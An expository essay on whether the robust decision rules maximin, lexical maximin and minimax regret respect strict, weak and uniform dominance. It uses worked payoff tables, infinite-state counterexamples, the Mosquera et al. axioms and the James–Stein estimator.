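# Whether robust decision rules respect dominance under severe uncertainty

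## Decision tables, kinds of dominance and the three rules

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among acts whose results depend on facts the chooser does not know. The usual advice is to give each possibility a probability and take the act with the highest average payoff. Robust decision rules are for choices in which nobody trusts the probabilities. They rank acts by the worst each can do, and the best known are maximin, lexical maximin and minimax regret. Statisticians, engineers, economists and political philosophers work with such rules. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, describes maximin as the leading approach in modern robust optimisation, which designs for the least favourable values of uncertain quantities.

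The principle of dominance also does without probabilities. It rules out an act if some other available act has a better outcome whatever the facts turn out to be. Hardly anyone rejects this principle. One would expect a cautious rule to comply with it, and the three rules mostly do on small tables. The exceptions differ considerably between rules and between senses of "dominance", so the definitions need some care.

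### One choice under three rules

A decision table has a row for each act, a column for each state and a payoff in each cell. The available acts form the menu. A state is one way the unknown facts might be, described fully enough to determine every act's payoff. In *Characterizing cautious choice*, Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) write the table as a triple (A, Ω, u), where A is the set of acts, Ω is the set of states and u(a, ω) is the payoff of act a in state ω. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how much the chooser values each result, and need not be amounts of money.

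Under severe uncertainty, the chooser can list the states and fill in the table but trusts no probabilities for the states. In *Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley calls it risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, uncertainty when she can form a judgement of them, and ignorance when she knows nothing about the states. Partial ignorance of the probabilities is usually called ambiguity. Bradley adds that authors draw these lines in different places. Severe uncertainty is at the ignorance end of this range. On Sniedovich's strict version, all anyone knows about the true state is that it is on the list.

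Suppose a farmer has to sow a field before she knows the season. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Dry | Normal | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Millet | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Maize | 2 | 9 | 8 |

Under maximin she chooses a crop whose worst payoff is highest, which means an act a on the menu that maximizes the minimum of u(a, ω) over the states. The worst payoffs, which decision theorists call security levels, are 3 for grass, 3 for millet and 2 for maize. Grass and millet tie, and maize is ruled out despite its payoffs of 9 and 8.

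Lexical maximin, or leximin, breaks the tie. It sorts each row from worst to best, so grass becomes 3, 3, 6, millet 3, 4, 5, and maize 2, 8, 9. It then compares the rows place by place and stops at the first difference. Grass and millet both have 3 in the first place, but in the second place millet has 4 and grass has 3, so the farmer sows millet. Gray's *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance* defines one act as better than another if at some rank q its q-th lowest payoff is higher and the two acts have equal payoffs at every lower rank. Because leximin compares payoffs by rank and not by state, it never compares grass's 6 in the wet season with millet's 3.

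Minimax regret needs a new table. The regret of an act in a state is the best payoff on the menu in that state minus the act's own payoff there: r(a, ω) = max u(b, ω) − u(a, ω), with the maximum taken over every act b on the menu. The best payoffs in the three seasons are 5, 9 and 8, which gives:

| Regret | Dry | Normal | Wet | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Millet | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
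| Maize | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under minimax regret, the farmer must choose maize, the crop whose largest regret is smallest and the one crop that maximin and leximin both rule out. Millet can leave her 5 short of what she might have had, while maize never leaves her more than 3 short. Gray writes regrets as negative numbers and applies maximin to the regret table, which shows that minimax regret is close to maximin but differs in where the zero of each column lies.

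The three rules also use different information about the payoffs. Maximin and dominance depend only on the order of the payoffs, as the course notes *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* point out, and so does leximin. Regret is calculated by subtraction, so it also depends on the size of the gaps between payoffs. If the payoff of maize in a dry season changes from 2 to −10, all nine payoffs keep their order, and maximin and leximin give the same answers as before. But the largest regret of maize rises from 3 to 15, so the regret rule now chooses millet, whose largest regret is 5.

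### Strict, weak and uniform dominance

None of the three crops dominates another, since each beats each of the others in at least one season. Suppose a dealer offers the farmer a free seed coating that adds 1 to the maize payoff in every season. Coated maize then pays (3, 10, 9), while plain maize pays (2, 9, 8). Coated maize strictly dominates plain maize because it pays more in every state.

Now suppose the coating works only in normal seasons, so its row is (2, 10, 8). Coated maize still weakly dominates plain maize because it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Believing in God weakly dominates not believing in the same way in Gray's first table for Pascal's wager. If God exists, the believer gets heaven and the unbeliever gets hell, and if God doesn't exist, neither gains or loses anything.

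Uniform dominance is more demanding. One act uniformly dominates another if it yields more in every state by at least some fixed positive amount. The coating that works in every season meets this standard, with 1 as the fixed amount. In any finite table, strict dominance implies uniform dominance, because the smallest gap between the two acts is positive and can serve as the fixed amount. With infinitely many states, one act can strictly dominate another without uniformly dominating it. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one act yields 1/n in state n while another yields 0 in every state. The first act strictly dominates the second, but its advantage falls below any fixed positive amount when n is large enough.

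Uniform dominance implies strict dominance, which implies weak dominance. A rule that excludes every weakly dominated act therefore excludes every strictly or uniformly dominated act, while a rule that excludes only uniformly dominated acts may permit many that are strictly or weakly dominated.

The literature uses other names for these relations, which can mislead. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) calls one procedure "uniformly better" than another when it weakly dominates the other. Gray's "strict dominance" is also weak dominance as defined here. In *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, Gray calls what we call strict dominance "weak Pareto", and complains that his course's textbook calls it strict dominance. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls the same relation "Strong Domination".

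### Why dominance is thought binding

The argument for dominance goes by cases. If act b strictly dominates act a, then b has a higher payoff in every state. One of the states must obtain, so the chooser can know that b will have the higher payoff before she knows which state it is. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so distrust of probabilities is no objection to it. If she later comes to trust some probabilities, they will not reverse the conclusion on a finite table, since any weighted average of b's payoffs exceeds the same average for a. Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes dominance as the most basic preference that rationality requires and builds the rest of decision theory from it.

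The case for respecting weak dominance is somewhat weaker. The chooser knows only that b will turn out no worse than a and might turn out better. If she could rule out the states in which b turns out better, she would lose nothing by taking a. But under severe uncertainty she has no grounds for ruling out any state on her list, so she still has a reason to take b and none to take a.

All this assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state obtains. In an invented case where it does, a town is deciding whether to build a levee, and somebody draws up this table.

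| | Town floods | Town stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | 0 | 10 |
| Levee | −2 | 8 |

Not building the levee has a payoff 2 higher in each column, so it strictly dominates building. Maximin, leximin and minimax regret also recommend not building. This is terrible advice, because the purpose of a levee is to move the town from one column to the other. The mistake is in the choice of columns, so we can instead use states that the town cannot influence, and assume that the levee would hold against any rise in the river.

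| | River stays low | River rises |
|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10 | 0 |
| Levee | 8 | 8 |

Neither act dominates the other now, and all three rules rank the levee higher. Its worst payoff is 8, compared with 0 for the other act, and its largest regret is 2, compared with 8.

Wald's set-up has this independence built in, because the experimenter chooses a procedure but not the true distribution, and in the game that Wald uses as a model each side chooses knowing nothing about the other's choice. A subtler kind of dependence arises when an act is evidence about the state without causing it. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter, also called *Decision Theory*, presents Richard Jeffrey's theory as an improvement on Leonard Savage's because it applies to states that depend probabilistically on acts. That helps little under severe uncertainty, because the chooser has no trusted probabilities with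 which to detect the dependence. Whoever draws the table has to choose states that are independent of the acts, as with the river.

### Permitting, requiring and tying

A decision rule takes a menu and returns the act or acts that are best by its standard. It permits every act it returns, requires an act if it is the only one returned, and excludes the rest. In Sniedovich's worked example, three alternatives have security levels (lowest payoffs) of 4, 1 and 3, so maximin requires the first. The table that opens the same tutorial differs in one cell, which has a 4 instead of a 3. This raises the third alternative's security level to 4, so maximin permits both the first and third alternatives and requires neither.

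Whether maximin violates dominance therefore depends on whether we mean what it permits, what it requires or how it ranks acts. Suppose the farmer can choose only between plain maize (2, 9, 8) and the maize whose coating works in normal seasons (2, 10, 8). Both have a worst payoff of 2, so maximin permits both and requires neither, although the coated seed weakly dominates plain maize. If millet is available again, maximin excludes both kinds of maize because millet's worst payoff is 3, but it still ranks them equally. A rule can thus rank an act level with one that dominates it without permitting either, in which case the fault in the ranking doesn't affect what the farmer sows.

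One of the axioms that Mosquera and colleagues use to characterise maximin bears directly on the matter. They call it Inclusion of Weak Dominators: if the rule selects an act, it also selects any act on the menu that weakly dominates it. No rule that satisfies this axiom can require a dominated act while the dominator is available. Maximin satisfies it, so the worst that maximin can do with such a pair is to permit both. (Matters change when the dominator is a coin flip between two other acts and the coin flip is not itself on the menu.)

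A referee for Mosquera and colleagues objected that maximin, on some infinite tables, breaks "the basic requirement that a strictly dominated action should not be chosen". They replied that this is a requirement of rational choice, which seeks a best act, whereas cautious choice aims to avoid disastrous outcomes. The reply seems right but limited. Someone who cares only about avoiding disaster has no reason to distinguish two acts that tie on their worst case, so she has no reason to prefer the dominated one. The defence therefore justifies permitting a dominated act but not requiring one. Even permission leaves her exposed in practice, since if she settles ties by habit or by lot she may well end up with less in every state. She can avoid this by discarding dominated acts from the permitted set, and on a finite menu at least one permitted act will always remain. If a rule required the dominated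 act, she would have to disobey the rule or accept the loss.

Teaching material tends to present the rules as respecting strict dominance. The TU Delft slides list Strong Domination among the axioms that all the criteria obey, and Gray reports that every rule in his course satisfies weak Pareto. Both use finite tables. With infinitely many states, maximin can permit a strictly dominated act, which prompted the referee's objection.

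### Wald, Savage and Milnor

The idea of minimizing a maximum is older than decision theory. Sniedovich traces it to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed adjusting land-survey measurements to minimize the largest remaining error, but admitted that he did not know how to do this in general.

Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics. An inspector, for example, has to accept or reject a batch of goods based on a sample. The risk of any procedure she uses is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of sampling, and it depends on the unknown share of defective goods. If she knew the prior distribution of that share, she could minimise the average risk. Wald thought that in many problems no such prior exists, or the experimenter does not know it, so in 1939 he proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. This is maximin with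 losses in place of payoffs. In 1945 he recast the problem as a game against Nature.

Wald defends the rule only mildly. In the 1950 book he grants that we can hardly suppose that Nature wants to maximise the risk, and says only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. His second reason for studying the rule is that it helps to prove theorems about dominance, that is, about which procedures are worth considering at all. He calls a procedure admissible if no other procedure weakly dominates it in risk, and he treats admissibility as a basic notion of the theory, defined separately from the minimax solution.

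*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces minimax regret to Savage's attempt to make sense of Wald. In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage defined loss as the shortfall from the best income obtainable in the actual state, and complained that Wald had not distinguished this from negative income. The two coincide only if the best obtainable income is zero in every state. In the farmer's table the best incomes are 5, 9 and 8, so minimising the maximum loss leads to maize, while minimising the maximum negative income leads to grass or millet. Savage thought minimising the maximum negative income was "ultra-pessimistic". It could even imply, absurdly, that no amount of experiment would make the chooser act differently than she would in complete ignorance.

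Savage meant his own version for a group whose members disagree. He thought a single person always has some probabilistic beliefs to go on, whereas such a group has no shared ones. Minimising the maximum loss ensures that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible". He adopted the word "regret" in his 1954 book, though only half-heartedly, according to Giocoli. By 1961 he was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure.

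By 1951, the year of Savage's review, several rules gave conflicting advice, and the mathematician John Milnor asked what would justify one over another. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied the rules through axioms, general conditions that one might want any rule to meet. The blog essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz had published his own characterisation before Milnor's paper, with axioms that he credited to Herman Chernoff.

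Milnor's axioms single out maximin provided that the ranges of payoffs possible in different states overlap, as Puppe and Schlag (2006) showed much later. If some states always pay less than all the others, a rule can ignore those bad states and still satisfy the axioms. Mosquera and colleagues extended the characterisation of maximin to infinite tables, but they had to give up one of Milnor's conditions, Strong Domination, which they replaced with Inclusion of Weak Dominators.

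## Maximin and acts with the same worst case

Maximin ranks acts only by their worst payoff, so two acts with the same worst payoff tie, whatever their other payoffs. All of maximin's problems with dominance between acts on the menu come from these ties. One tied act can weakly dominate the other, but it can strictly dominate the other only if there are infinitely many states.

### Finitely many states

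Suppose act b strictly dominates act a, and the table has finitely many columns. Then b's row has a smallest entry, which occurs in some state ω\*. In that state a pays less than b, and a's own worst payoff can't be higher than what a pays there. In symbols:

min u(b, ω) = u(b, ω\*) > u(a, ω\*) ≥ min u(a, ω).

So b's worst payoff is higher than a's, and maximin excludes a whenever b is on the menu. The proof does not depend on the number of acts, so it also covers infinite menus.

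For weak dominance, the proof fails at the strict inequality, because b may have the same payoff as a in ω\*. The farmer's two kinds of maize tied for this reason. In the smallest example, a has payoffs (1, 2) and b has payoffs (1, 3), and maximin permits both.

Maximin does exclude some weakly dominated acts. If a pays (1, 2) and b pays (2, 2), maximin excludes a because b's worst payoff is higher. When the menu contains only two such acts, maximin excludes the weakly dominated one exactly when the other pays more in every state where the dominated act is at its worst. An act that pays (1, 1, 5) therefore ties with one that pays (2, 1, 5), which pays more in only one of the first act's two worst states.

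How serious this is depends on which kind of dominance one takes to be binding. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance, which it defines as weak dominance. It also presents maximin as one of three prominent criteria. Yet someone who follows maximin alone can violate weak dominance by choosing (1, 2) over (1, 3), because both acts have the same worst case.

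### A table on which every act is dominated

With infinitely many states, a row need not have a smallest entry. The row 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. The usual remedy, which *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2023) adopts for such state spaces, is to replace minima and maxima with limiting values. The infimum, which replaces the minimum, is the greatest number that no entry falls below. For this row it is 0. Mosquera and colleagues also define maximin with the infimum, so the rule permits an act if no other act on the menu has a higher infimum.

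In their main example, the acts and the states are both the integers, and act a pays arctan(a − ω) in state ω. The arctangent function rises from −π/2 to π/2 (about −1.571 to 1.571) without reaching either limit, so an act pays more the further its number is above the state's. These are the payoffs of acts 1 and 2 in four of the states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 10 | State 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
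| Act 1 | 0 | −0.7854 | −1.4601 | −1.5607 |
| Act 2 | 0.7854 | 0 | −1.4464 | −1.5606 |
| Advantage of act 2 | 0.7854 | 0.7854 | 0.0137 | 0.0001 |

For each act on the menu, the next act strictly dominates it by paying more in every state. But each act's payoffs fall towards −π/2 as the state number grows, so all the acts have the same infimum, −π/2, and maximin permits them all.

The full menu isn't a fair test, because every act on it is strictly dominated. A rule that excluded all such acts would leave the chooser with nothing to choose. The table is also symmetric, since adding 1 to the number of every act and every state leaves it unchanged. A rule that ignores labels must therefore treat act 1 as it treats act 2, act 2 as it treats act 3, and so on, so it has to permit all the acts or none.

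A menu with only acts 1 and 2 is a fair test. Nothing on it dominates act 2, so a rule could exclude act 1 and still permit act 2. The symmetry argument doesn't apply either, because no single relabelling of the states exchanges the two rows. Maximin still permits both acts. The 2005 working paper by Mosquera and colleagues contained only the full menu. The published version adds the two-act menu and includes the referee's objection.

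They sum up the difficulties in a table, for problems in which the acts, the states or both are infinite in number.

| | Finite acts, infinite states | Infinite acts, finite states | Both infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a maximin act be strictly dominated? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can there be no maximin act at all? | No | Yes | Yes |

The two difficulties have different causes. With infinitely many states, a row may have no smallest entry, and with infinitely many acts, the menu may have no highest worst payoff. Their example of the latter has acts 1, 2, 3 and so on, where act a pays a/(a + 1) in every state. The worst payoffs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with no highest, so maximin permits nothing. Here too, every act is strictly dominated. Maximin thus permits every act on one of these two menus and none on the other, and neither answer helps the chooser much.

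### When the dominating act attains its worst case

The proof for finite tables used finiteness only to find the state ω\* in which b has its worst value. If b has such a state, the proof works for any number of states. So maximin excludes a strictly dominated act whenever the menu contains a strict dominator that attains its worst value in some state rather than only approaching it.

Maximin respects strict dominance if the dominating act attains its worst case. It isn't enough for the dominated act to attain its own. In the earlier pair, a pays 0 in every state and b pays 1/n in state n, so a attains its worst case and b doesn't. Both infima are 0, and maximin permits a. The condition isn't necessary, however. If b paid 1/n + 1/10 in state n, it still wouldn't attain its infimum, but that infimum would be 1/10 and maximin would exclude a.

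Many practical problems meet the condition automatically because their payoffs vary continuously with the state and their state space is compact. Roughly speaking, a space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, including both ends, form a compact space. A continuous function on a compact space always reaches its minimum, so maximin respects strict dominance in these problems.

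Compactness and continuity both matter. Suppose b yields a payoff equal to the temperature and a yields 0. If the temperature can be anything above 0 but not 0 itself, the infimum of b's payoffs is 0, no state attains it, and maximin permits a. Now suppose the temperature can also be 0, and b yields 1 there but is otherwise unchanged. The state space is then compact, but b's payoff jumps at 0, so b still has no smallest payoff.

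If we add a state, "infinity", to the integer example, in which every act pays the limiting value of −π/2, then act 2 attains its worst case. But it also ties with act 1 in that state, so it now dominates act 1 only weakly. The original two-act menu therefore resembles the choice between (1, 2) and (1, 3), but without the state in which the acts tie. Someone who is untroubled by maximin's ties in finite tables has little reason to be much more worried by this one, and someone who objects to permitting act 1 should probably also object to permitting (1, 2).

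Whether the problem arises can also depend on how the modeller writes down the payoffs. If payoffs are in whole pence and there is a limit to how much an act can lose, every act attains its worst case, because only finitely many amounts lie between that limit and any given payoff. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, assumes that the function to be minimised attains its minimum. Under that assumption, maximin never permits a strictly dominated act when the act that dominates it is available.

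### Uniform dominance and losses without a floor

Maximin excludes any uniformly dominated act whose payoffs are bounded below. Suppose b's payoff exceeds a's by at least some fixed ε > 0 in every state, and let m be the infimum of a's payoffs. Then b's payoff is never less than m + ε, so b has a higher infimum than a, and maximin excludes a. This holds even if neither act attains its infimum.

So if payoffs have a lower bound and maximin permits an act that another available act strictly dominates, the dominating act's advantage must become arbitrarily small in some states, though it can be as large as we like in others. If act b in the earlier example paid a million in state 1 and 1/n in every later state n, maximin would still permit the act that always pays 0.

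The floor is essential. Suppose a yields −n in state n and b yields −n + 1, so b is better by 1 in every state. The payoffs of both acts fall without limit, so both have an infimum of minus infinity and maximin permits either. When losses are unlimited, someone who follows maximin alone may therefore turn down a sure gain of 1.

Mosquera and colleagues consider only bounded payoffs. They argue that this loses no generality because the arctangent can compress any table of payoffs into a bounded one without changing their order. Compressing the rows −n and −n + 1 gives arctan(−n) and arctan(1 − n), which are the payoffs of acts 0 and 1 in the positive states of their own example. They are right that compression changes nothing for maximin or strict dominance, because both depend only on the order of the payoffs. But it destroys uniform dominance, because the constant gap of 1 between the rows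 becomes a gap that shrinks towards 0. Bounding the payoffs is therefore harmless for their theorem, but whether maximin respects uniform dominance has to be checked on the payoffs before compression.

### The same tie in statistics

A well-known problem in statistics has the same structure. A statistician has to estimate p unknown quantities from one noisy measurement of each, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. Her loss is the sum of the squared estimation errors. The obvious estimator uses each measurement as the estimate of its quantity. Its risk, the expected loss, equals p whatever the true quantities are. No estimator has a lower maximum risk, so Wald's minimax rule, which is maximin for losses, permits the obvious one.

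George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, describe how Charles Stein proved in 1956 that another estimator dominates the usual one when there are three or more quantities to estimate. In 1961 he and Willard James gave an explicit formula for such an estimator. It multiplies the list of measurements x by 1 − (p − 2)/‖x‖², where p is the number of quantities and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. This generally pulls the estimates towards zero, and the estimator's risk is below p whatever the true quantities are.

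No estimator has a lower maximum risk than the obvious one, so the new estimator's risk must come arbitrarily close to p without reaching it. The post *Stein's Paradox* uses this to explain how the obvious estimator can be both minimax and inadmissible.

A bound from the statisticians Efron and Morris shows how much the James–Stein estimator's advantage depends on the initial guess. They consider a version that pulls the estimates towards any chosen guess. With ten quantities, the obvious estimator has a risk of 10. The James–Stein estimator has a risk of 2 if the guess is exactly right. By the bound, its risk is at most about 9.41 if the squared distance between the guess and the truth is 100, and at most about 9.994 if the squared distance is 10,000. Its risk approaches 10 as the distance grows, so the two estimators are equal under minimax, which compares only worst-case risk.

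George and colleagues say that the James–Stein estimator "uniformly dominated" the obvious one, meaning its risk is lower everywhere. In the terms used here, that is strict dominance, since the advantage has no positive minimum. For this problem, strict dominance is no harder to achieve than weak dominance. According to *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012), if any estimator weakly dominates the obvious one, then some estimator has lower risk at every parameter value.

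Unlike the full menu of integers, the menu of estimators is a fair test, because the improvements come to an end. The James–Stein estimator is itself dominated by a version that never lets the multiplying factor fall below zero. But in 1971 William Strawderman found estimators for five or more quantities that dominate the obvious one and that nothing dominates. So a statistician can keep the minimax guarantee and avoid dominance, but she needs more than the minimax rule to choose such an estimator.

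### Nine axioms for maximin

In all these cases maximin permits the dominated act alongside its dominator but never requires the dominated act, because maximin satisfies Inclusion of Weak Dominators. If b pays at least as much as a in every state, then no payoff of b falls below the infimum of a, so the infimum of b is at least as high. If a is among the maximin acts, b must be too. This proof covers weak and strict dominance and any number of states, and it holds even if an act's payoffs have no minimum or no lower bound.

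Mosquera and colleagues adopted the axiom in place of Milnor's Strong Domination, which requires a rule to exclude every strictly dominated act. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, also used Strong Domination for finite tables. Maximin violates Strong Domination on the integers, so no list of axioms that includes this condition can characterise maximin on infinite tables. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) lists a dominance axiom of the same form as the one Mosquera and colleagues adopted, under which any act that dominates an optimal act is itself optimal.

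Mosquera and colleagues combine the new axiom with eight others.

| Axiom | Condition on the rule |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | Relabelling the acts or the states makes no difference |
| Independence of irrelevant actions | If acts leave the menu and at least one permitted act remains, the rule permits exactly the formerly permitted acts that remain |
| Inheritance of nonemptiness | If the rule permits something, it still does after finitely many acts join the menu |
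| Inclusion of weak dominators | If the rule permits an act, it permits every act on the menu that weakly dominates it |
| Duplication of states | Adding copies of existing columns makes no difference |
| Continuity | If the rule permits an act in every table of a convergent series, it permits the act in the limiting table |
| Restricted nonemptiness | If the menu has a maximin act, the rule permits something |
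| Convexity | If the rule permits two acts, it permits a fair coin flip between them when that joins the menu |
| One-state rationality | If there is only one state, the rule permits exactly the acts with the highest payoff |

They prove that maximin is the only rule that satisfies all nine conditions. The statement of Restricted Nonemptiness refers to maximin, which is a little awkward in a characterisation of maximin, but they add that the condition is unnecessary if the menu is finite.

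The proof first shows that a rule satisfying the axioms can depend only on an act's lowest and highest payoffs, and then that it can't depend on the highest either. Suppose there are three states and the rule permits (8, 0, 0). It must also permit (0, 8, 0) if that is available, because the two acts have the same lowest and highest payoffs. By Convexity it permits the coin flip between them, which pays (4, 4, 0). That act has the same lowest and highest payoffs as (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), so the rule permits those as well, and then their coin flip (2, 2, 0). The halving can continue indefinitely, and in the limit Continuity makes the rule permit (0, 0, 0) alongside (8, 0, 0).

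But (8, 0, 0) weakly dominates (0, 0, 0). So the axioms imply that the rule sometimes permits a weakly dominated act, even with three states. Anyone who wants to exclude such acts has to give up at least one of the nine axioms. Lexical maximin, for example, violates Duplication of States and Continuity.

Replacing Strong Domination also makes the axioms less demanding about dominance than they might seem. A rule that permits every act on every menu trivially satisfies Inclusion of Weak Dominators, and it satisfies all the other axioms except One-state Rationality. Because that axiom concerns choices without any uncertainty, the theorem gives little reassurance to someone who thinks a rule ought to exclude bad acts.

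The continuity axiom must be weakened before the theorem holds on infinite tables. As stated, it covers any series of tables in which each cell converges, and maximin violates it. Let act a yield 0 in every state. In the k-th table, let act b yield 1 in states 1 to k and −1 in all later states. Maximin requires a in each of these tables, because b's worst payoff is −1. But each cell of b's row eventually stays at 1, so in the limiting table b yields 1 in every state and maximin excludes a. Maximin does satisfy the axiom if it covers only series that converge uniformly, meaning that the largest gap between a table and the limiting table shrinks to zero. The rest of the proof uses only such series. With finitely many states, the axiom needs no change.

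### Does caution favour the dominated act?

When Mosquera and colleagues defended maximin against the referee, they compared cautious choice with Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which a chooser settles for any act that is good enough. Their appeal to avoiding disaster explains why maximin ranks acts 1 and 2 equally, but it is less clear whether a cautious person should be indifferent between them.

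Suppose she counts any payoff below −1.4 as a disaster. Act 1 then brings disaster in state 7 and every later state, while act 2 does so only from state 8. Wherever she draws the line between −π/2 and π/2, act 2 avoids disaster in every state in which act 1 avoids it, and in one more. If the aim is to avoid disaster, that seems a fairly good reason to take act 2.

If one act dominates another, it never falls below a given line in a state where the other stays above it, so caution in this sense never favours the dominated act. It may give no guidance, however. If the line is at 1.5, for example, (1, 2) and (1, 3) both bring disaster in the first state only. The reply works better on that finite table, where strict dominance is not at issue, than on the integers, where the referee raised the objection.

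Caution probably has little to do with the failure either. Maximax, the optimist's rule, ranks acts by their best possible payoffs. On the integers, every act's payoffs approach π/2 as the state number falls but never reach it, so maximax also permits act 1 alongside act 2. That result would be hard to defend as a way to avoid disaster. Both rules fail because they reduce each act's row of payoffs to a single limiting value, and two rows can share that value even when one is higher in every state.

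A cautious chooser can still break ties. Ilan Nehama finds the plain worst-case rule too coarse for games in which players know nothing of each other's preferences, and proposes MINthenMAX, which compares acts by their worst outcome and breaks ties by their best. Under this rule, the chooser picks (1, 3) over (1, 2) without giving up any security. The rule doesn't help with acts 1 and 2 on the integers, because they approach the same limits at both ends.

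A different defence of choosing act 1 is satisficing, where someone who has found an acceptable act may not think it worth the effort to look for a better one. That is often a sensible reason to stop searching when there are many options, but it doesn't apply to someone who is already considering both acts and can see that act 2 gives a better outcome in every state.

The chooser loses nothing by picking act 1 if Nature can respond to her choice. Sniedovich describes maximin as a game of this kind, in which the chooser moves first and Nature, a consistent adversary, then selects the least favourable state for her act. When the states are the integers, no state is least favourable, but Nature can always answer act 2 with a state one higher than it would have used against act 1. The payoff is then the same, so she has no reason to prefer act 2. But this setup makes the state depend on her choice,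 as in the levee table with columns for a flooded and a dry town, and the argument for dominance assumed that it doesn't. If the state is independent of her choice, act 1 gives her less than act 2 in every state.

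## Lexical maximin and the order of bad outcomes

Maximin permits both (1, 2) and (1, 3) because it compares only their worst payoffs. Lexical maximin breaks the tie by comparing their second-worst payoffs, so it requires (1, 3). (A rule that puts safety strictly before reward is also called "lexical", but it ranks aims rather than bad outcomes.) On finite tables, one version of lexical maximin never permits a weakly dominated act. But when an act has its worst payoff in several states, it's unclear which payoff counts as second-worst, and one tempting way to decide makes the rule worse than maximin.

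### Two versions of the rule

Gray's definition is the version by rank, which the farmer used to choose millet over grass. It counts every state separately, so a payoff that occurs in two states appears twice in the sorted row.

The version by value counts each payoff once, however many states it occurs in. It compares the acts' worst payoffs and, if they tie, removes every state where each act has its own worst payoff, then compares the worst of what remains, repeating this until the payoffs differ. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes on jzhao.xyz, calls this version "Leximin" and uses "Leximin\*" for the version that removes only one instance of the minimum at a time.

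| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Sorted by rank | Sorted by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Act b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

When outcomes are compared by rank, b is preferred because its second-worst outcome is 1 and a's is 0. Comparing distinct values instead favors a, whose second-lowest value is 2 against b's 1, even though b weakly dominates a.

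With finitely many states, the version by rank never selects a weakly dominated act. Suppose b weakly dominates a, and let t be b's k-th lowest payoff. Then b's payoff is t or less in at least k states. In those states a's payoff is no higher than b's, so a's k-th lowest payoff is at most t. This holds for every k, so b's sorted row is at least as high as a's at every position. The sorted rows can't be identical, because b's payoffs have the larger sum. At the first position where they differ, b's row is therefore higher, and the rule excludes a from a menu of any size that includes b. Two acts tie only if they have the same payoffs in a different order, and then neither dominates the other.

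On this menu, the version by value requires a. Maximin never requires a weakly dominated act, because it satisfies Inclusion of Weak Dominators. The loss can also be large. Suppose there are a hundred states, and one act pays 0 in the first 99 and 2 in the last. The other pays 0 in the first state, 1.9 in the next 98 and 2 in the last. The version by value requires the first act, because its second-lowest value is 2 and the other act's is 1.9. On finite tables, the version by value never violates strict dominance, because the dominating act has the higher worst payoff and so wins the first comparison.

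### Why people delete by value

The mistake comes partly from wording. Asked for the second-worst thing that could happen, most people would naturally name the next better outcome, even if the worst outcome also occurs in another state.

Another, more respectable reason is that the version by rank depends on how the modeller divides the states. Suppose one crop pays 0 in a wet season and 3 in a dry one, while another pays 2 in a wet season and 0 in a dry one. Both have a worst payoff of 0, and the first crop wins in the second position, with 3 against 2. Now suppose the farmer splits the wet season into two columns, one for early rain and one for late rain, although the timing makes no difference to either crop. Ordered from worst to best, the payoffs are now 0, 0, 3 for the first crop and 0, 2, 2 for the second, so the second crop wins.

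| | Wet, early rain | Wet, late rain | Dry | Sorted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crop | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Second crop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 |

The second crop now wins. If she also splits the dry season in two, the sorted rows become 0, 0, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 2, 2, and the first crop wins again, although she has learned nothing about the weather or the crops. If she had probabilities she trusted, the two halves of a split state would share the probability of the whole and splitting would change nothing, but under severe uncertainty she can only count columns. The version by value gives the same answer however she draws the table, because it always compares {0, 3} with {0, 2}.

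This is a real but limited fault in the version by rank. Splitting states can reverse the order of two acts only if their worst payoffs are exactly equal. Such ties are rare if payoffs vary finely, but common if many acts can lead to the same worst outcome, such as bankruptcy. And if b weakly dominates a, it still does however the states are split, so the version by rank still excludes a.

Pattanaik and Peleg (1984), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering*, give a fuller case for ignoring repeats. They rank sets of possible outcomes, without saying which outcome goes with which state. One of their reasons is that any list of states is somewhat arbitrary. Seasonal rainfall might be anything from 5 to 40 inches, and nothing in the weather dictates a division into inadequate, adequate and excessive. On sets, lexical maximin amounts to the version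 by value. (If one set runs out of outcomes first, they rank it lower, so (0, 0) loses to (0, 1).)

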